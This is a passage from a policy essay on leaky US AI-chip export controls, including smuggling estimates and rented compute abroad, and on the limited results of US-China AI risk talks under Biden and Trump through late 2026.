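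More recently, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. The estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and combines two methods, one based on chips that reportedly disappeared from legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers in China's grey market.

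The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes journalists and prosecutors have found about a quarter of it, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for about 90% of the diverted computing power in its list: an alleged scheme by employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounts much of this evidence because it is still untested in court.

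About three-quarters of Epoch AI's total falls in 2025, nearly all of it after Biden's officials left office, but they left behind a weak enforcement system. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2024 that BIS funding had been mostly stagnant since 2010 and that the bureau did too few checks on where exports ended up. The inquiry began with American chips in Russian weapons, so the problem went well beyond China. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement.

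Senator John Kennedy told Kendler in July 2024 that BIS was not doing enough to shut down the smuggling networks (Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is 'Disturbing,' Senator Says* (2024)). Congress shares the blame because it sets the bureau's budget.

Campbell had no authority over that budget, but his own assessment of China makes the shortage harder to excuse. On 18 September 2024, he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) that "the Cold War pales in comparison to the multifaceted challenges that China presents", as The Washington Stand's *U.S. Official* (2024) reported. That July, he had called technology the "strategic high ground" before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and described how hard it was to loosen ties with China without hurting the American economy. That economic concern is a good reason to keep controls narrow, but it does not justify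 weak enforcement of existing controls.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power abroad. A company could send its data to chips in, say, Malaysia and get the results back over the internet. No chip entered China, and American rules generally allowed this. Jacob Stokes of CNAS raised the problem in February 2024, when he accepted the description of the controls as "leaky" (Export Compliance Daily's *Panelists Call for Tighter Chip Controls, Caution Around Quantum* (2024)). McCaul and Gallagher had already asked BIS to require licences for cloud computing. Commerce officials said they were looking for a way to restrict it, but the gap was still open when Biden left office.

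In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that McGuire (2026) describes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The rule bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, and requires licences to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also restores Biden-era restrictions, poorly enforced until then, that were meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

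Megaspeed shows why a customer's nationality on paper was a poor safeguard. McGuire writes that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity three weeks after the October 2023 rule blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. Within four days the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with financing and a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed counted as Singaporean.

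On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about the affair before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he probably became aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China, but had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any. Senators pressed him on how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no number. McGuire called the affair "a massive compliance failure" at the very least. He helped develop the original controls, so he has some interest in blaming the company rather than the rules, but he also identifies a gap in the rules, which do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, the server maker Aivres, was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

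### How much leaky controls still restrict

Raimondo's remark that holding China back was "a fool's errand" suggests a modest standard for the controls. If they are only meant to slow China while the United States invests at home, they can leak a good deal and still be useful. That aim is close to Campbell's emphasis on "running faster". In May 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where several of the policy's designers had worked, called the controls "imperfectly applied and imperfectly enforced" but said they had at least the signs of a huge success (Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025)).

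Epoch AI's figures mostly support her. Its median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about what one American company, xAI, had at the time. With the chips that China made or imported legally, the total is roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's supply. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, China's share would be only about 13%. Without controls, China's share would probably have been larger, since the country provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, though not all of that came from AI chips.

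Prices also suggest that the controls had an effect. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 restriction and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 each. An H100 cost around $25,000 from the manufacturer. The comparison exaggerates the extra cost, because the H20 is better at running finished models than its raw computing power implies. But companies with free access to better chips would probably not have bought so many H20s. Smuggled chips also cost up to twice the manufacturer's price.

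These figures exclude computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, so they understate what China could use. The leaks were valuable to Chinese developers, who, according to CNAS, had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips by 2025.

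## The charge that the AI talks achieved too little

While BIS was revising the chip rules, other American officials were trying to talk to Beijing about the dangers of AI. Under Biden, they secured one meeting of government experts and a short statement by the two presidents about nuclear weapons. Critics think this was too little but disagree about why. Some blame the chip controls, and some blame how the administration arranged the talks. Others think Beijing will not accept limits on AI until Washington puts much more pressure on it.

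In 2024, Campbell appears to have said nothing substantive about the talks in public, although he was deputy secretary of state for most of the year. Other officials, mainly Jake Sullivan, have defended the talks. Their defence fits the case that Sullivan and Campbell made in 2019 for managing competition with China, but it is not a statement of Campbell's own view.

### From Woodside to Lima

Before Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, news reports suggested that they might pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. Washington wanted that pledge, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject, but got neither. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The presidents did agree that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

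Lawfare offers several possible reasons for Beijing's caution. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, so it was offering China nothing new. Beijing may also have valued the proposal less because it came from a rival. Other states had doubts too, and Washington had just dropped similar wording from an international declaration on military AI to avoid putting them off. These are guesses about Chinese motives, but none depends on the chip controls.

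The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra and Center led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. According to the White House, the Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

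The Americans described their approach to AI safety and complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not say publicly what misuse they meant. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI industry. China also proposed joint research projects and wanted the United Nations to have a stronger role in governing AI. The meeting ended without a joint statement or any concrete decision, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The two governments did not hold another such session while Biden was president.

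When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and the official Chinese summary made the same point. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries, and reported that the Geneva talks were not believed to have dealt with nuclear decisions. The statement therefore seems to have resulted more from separate diplomacy than from the Geneva talks.

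The Lima statement applies only to the nuclear decision itself, whereas the American promise of 2022 also covered actions that inform the decision, which would plausibly include analysing radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. A president could keep to the Lima statement and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The statement also has no means of verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

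In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) defended the Lima statement by describing how hard it was to get. He wrote that it took more than a year because Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals". Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to distance itself somewhat from Moscow in public. He thinks the Lima statement proved that the US and China can manage risks constructively while competing.

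Sullivan was one of the main negotiators, but the dates support his account, since Washington failed to get an agreement at Woodside and got one in Lima twelve months later. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) likewise refers to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Still, the effort involved doesn't show how valuable the agreement was. It is good evidence that Beijing would sign up to a principle that required it to give up almost nothing, but weak evidence that it would accept limits on systems it wanted to build.

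### Whether the chip controls spoiled the talks

Paul Triolo and the technology executive Alvin Graylin made the broader case against the controls in a January 2025 essay in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that nobody could win an AI arms race between the United States and China, and that Washington's effort to stay ahead by restricting China was pushing both countries to race and making it harder for them to cooperate against shared dangers.

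The mechanism is plausible because a government that believes its rival wants to hold back its technology has reason to suspect that a proposed safety rule has the same purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander expect this reaction if Washington uses AI talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, and Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to make them less competitive.

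The best evidence that the controls got in the way comes from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation spent at least part of the only session on them. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes the delegates as motivated to get the controls lifted. Singer also mentions a possible "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, but notes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and thinks it should be rejected again. This shows that Beijing wanted relief from the controls, but not what it would have done about safety in return, or what it would have done without the controls.

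The United States and China reached the Biden-era agreements while the chip controls were in force. BIS had tightened the controls shortly before Woodside, and they were still in place at Lima. Graylin and Triolo could answer that the Lima agreement was too minor a concession to count, and that the controls prevented something more ambitious. That may be true, but nobody has identified a more ambitious proposal that China was ready to accept.

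The controls may have given Beijing a reason to attend. Chris McGuire, who led policy on US-China AI issues at Biden's NSC, argues that China had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety because it saw this as a way to get American technology. If he is right, China would have had less to complain about in Geneva if it had free access to chips, but also less interest in going. However, McGuire wants the controls tightened, so he has reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames the controls.

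### Delegations and follow-up

McGuire also gives the bluntest account of what went wrong at the talks, writing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent "leading technical experts" to explain the most serious shared risks, while China "sent diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls". Singer also describes a mismatch, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. All four are American commentators, and it is unclear how independent their accounts are of one another.

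The evidence that the two governments came to Geneva for different purposes is stronger than the evidence that China sent nobody who understood the technology. The official list of delegations includes China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, which all deal with AI directly. The list names organisations, not individuals, so these bodies could have sent officials who handle foreign relations rather than specialists. China's public summary came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which suggests that diplomats were in charge. On the American side, Chhabra and Center were policy officials too, whatever expertise they had.

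The planning is still open to criticism. The Geneva meeting followed months of preparation, and Beijing had been protesting against the export controls since 2022, so its complaints there can hardly have been a surprise. McGuire thinks Washington should make clear before any future dialogue that the controls are not on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and want specialists from both governments to meet regularly to compare methods for testing models, without bargaining over concessions. Singer would also start with testing methods, but within limits. For example, neither side should reveal how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the risks.

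American officials presented the Geneva talks as a beginning. The White House called open lines of communication on AI risk "an important part of responsibly managing competition". In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing the talks and suggested that the two governments could exchange information about how they align advanced AI systems with human values.

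Sullivan concedes that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results" but says it identified critical risks that needed more work. This makes the lack of a second session harder to defend, because the administration had eight months left. The public record does not show which government was responsible. As the State Department's second-ranking official, Campbell would bear part of the department's share of any blame, though nothing public connects him with a decision to let the talks lapse.

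### Pressure and the wider case against managing the rivalry

McGuire doubts that better planning would have been enough. He thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists misusing AI, so it will not accept a limit that makes catching up harder. He considers three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the controls and trust China to behave well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls. He recommends the third, combined with talks limited to safety.

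He estimates that China was eight months behind in AI before the May 2026 summit, and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then have more to fear from American AI and more to gain from an agreement that restrained both sides. It would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would help Washington detect cheating.

McGuire's own evidence fits this plan badly. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. A larger American lead would make a proposed agreement look even more like an attempt to do that. His historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow quickly agreed on a hotline and a limited nuclear test ban. But he attributes those agreements to the shock of nearly going to war, which supports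 waiting for a crisis more than it supports export controls. The plan also requires the United States to accept some limits on its own AI just when it is furthest ahead.

Shortly before the Geneva talks, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher criticized Biden's China policy more broadly in *Foreign Affairs*. Their essay, "No Substitute for Victory", argued that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it, which contradicts the premise of Campbell and Sullivan's 2019 article. They thought Biden's officials valued meetings and a calmer relationship too highly while Beijing continued to act against American interests, and they were willing to accept more friction.

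Doshi, Campbell's later co-author, replied in the same magazine. He argued that Washington cannot count on changing China's political system, and that trying would raise the risk of escalation and drive allies away. He said the administration was competing hard and using diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into war.

About two weeks after the Lima statement, the administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. This supports Doshi, because it suggests that dialogue had not made the administration soft. If it had, the administration should have held back on chips to protect the statement. Pottinger and Gallagher have a better case about results, since in four years the administration obtained no Chinese commitment on AI that would have required Beijing to change its plans.

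### The record since Biden left office

The Trump administration loosened restrictions on chip sales to China in 2025 and again in January 2026, so the later talks partly test the argument that the controls were the obstacle. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. According to CNAS, there had been no further talks as of early May 2026.

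Later that month in Beijing, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had confirmed this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent led the American side, and the agenda also included rare earths and other economic issues. McGuire had recommended a separate technical forum, as had MacCarthy and Schonander. This session was nearly the opposite, because it put AI safety next to the subjects on which each government wanted concessions.

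At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text kept the ordinary name (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In 2024, China-US Focus had already questioned the value of an AI hotline because earlier crisis channels between the two countries had worked poorly.

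By November the channel was still unfinished. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased Bessent as saying that the governments were "establishing" it. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safeguards. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one, so the agreement is best treated as unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due that month took place.

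This is more regular contact than Biden achieved, but the two governments have not announced any shared safety test or any limit on a model. The timing also gives only weak support to the idea that looser chip rules made the difference:

| Meeting | American chip policy at the time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tightened the month before | Agreement to hold expert talks |
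| Geneva, May 2024 | 2023 rules in force | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | 2023 rules in force | Statement on nuclear decisions |
| South Korea, October 2025 | H20 sales cleared in August | No detailed discussion |
| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales allowed since January | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | First H200s delivered in August | Agreement on an incident channel |
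| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened that month | Call by Xi for more coordination |

Clearing H20 sales did not lead to a serious discussion of AI when the leaders met in South Korea, and they still met warmly in Shenzhen after Washington had restricted China's access to rented chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, writes that the Shenzhen meeting took place amid "fresh friction" over the new rule. Seven meetings are too few to establish a pattern, and an agreement to talk does not itself limit AI.

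Other changes could explain the progress of 2026 at least as well. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and would not be released publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for efforts to restart the talks. Both governments now worried that such a model could help criminals attack banks or power grids, a concern that was much less pressing in 2024. Chinese researchers had also started to take extreme risks more seriously. Singer cites Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for these risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder considered similar to his company's.

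The change of president also matters, because Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by November and had a trade truce to protect. Each therefore had reasons largely unrelated to chips for announcing progress on AI. Neither seemed ready to restrain his own industry. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that before the September talks, the Trump administration was rejecting calls from American AI companies to slow development, and China's Foreign Ministry was warning against "fear-mongering" over the same proposals.
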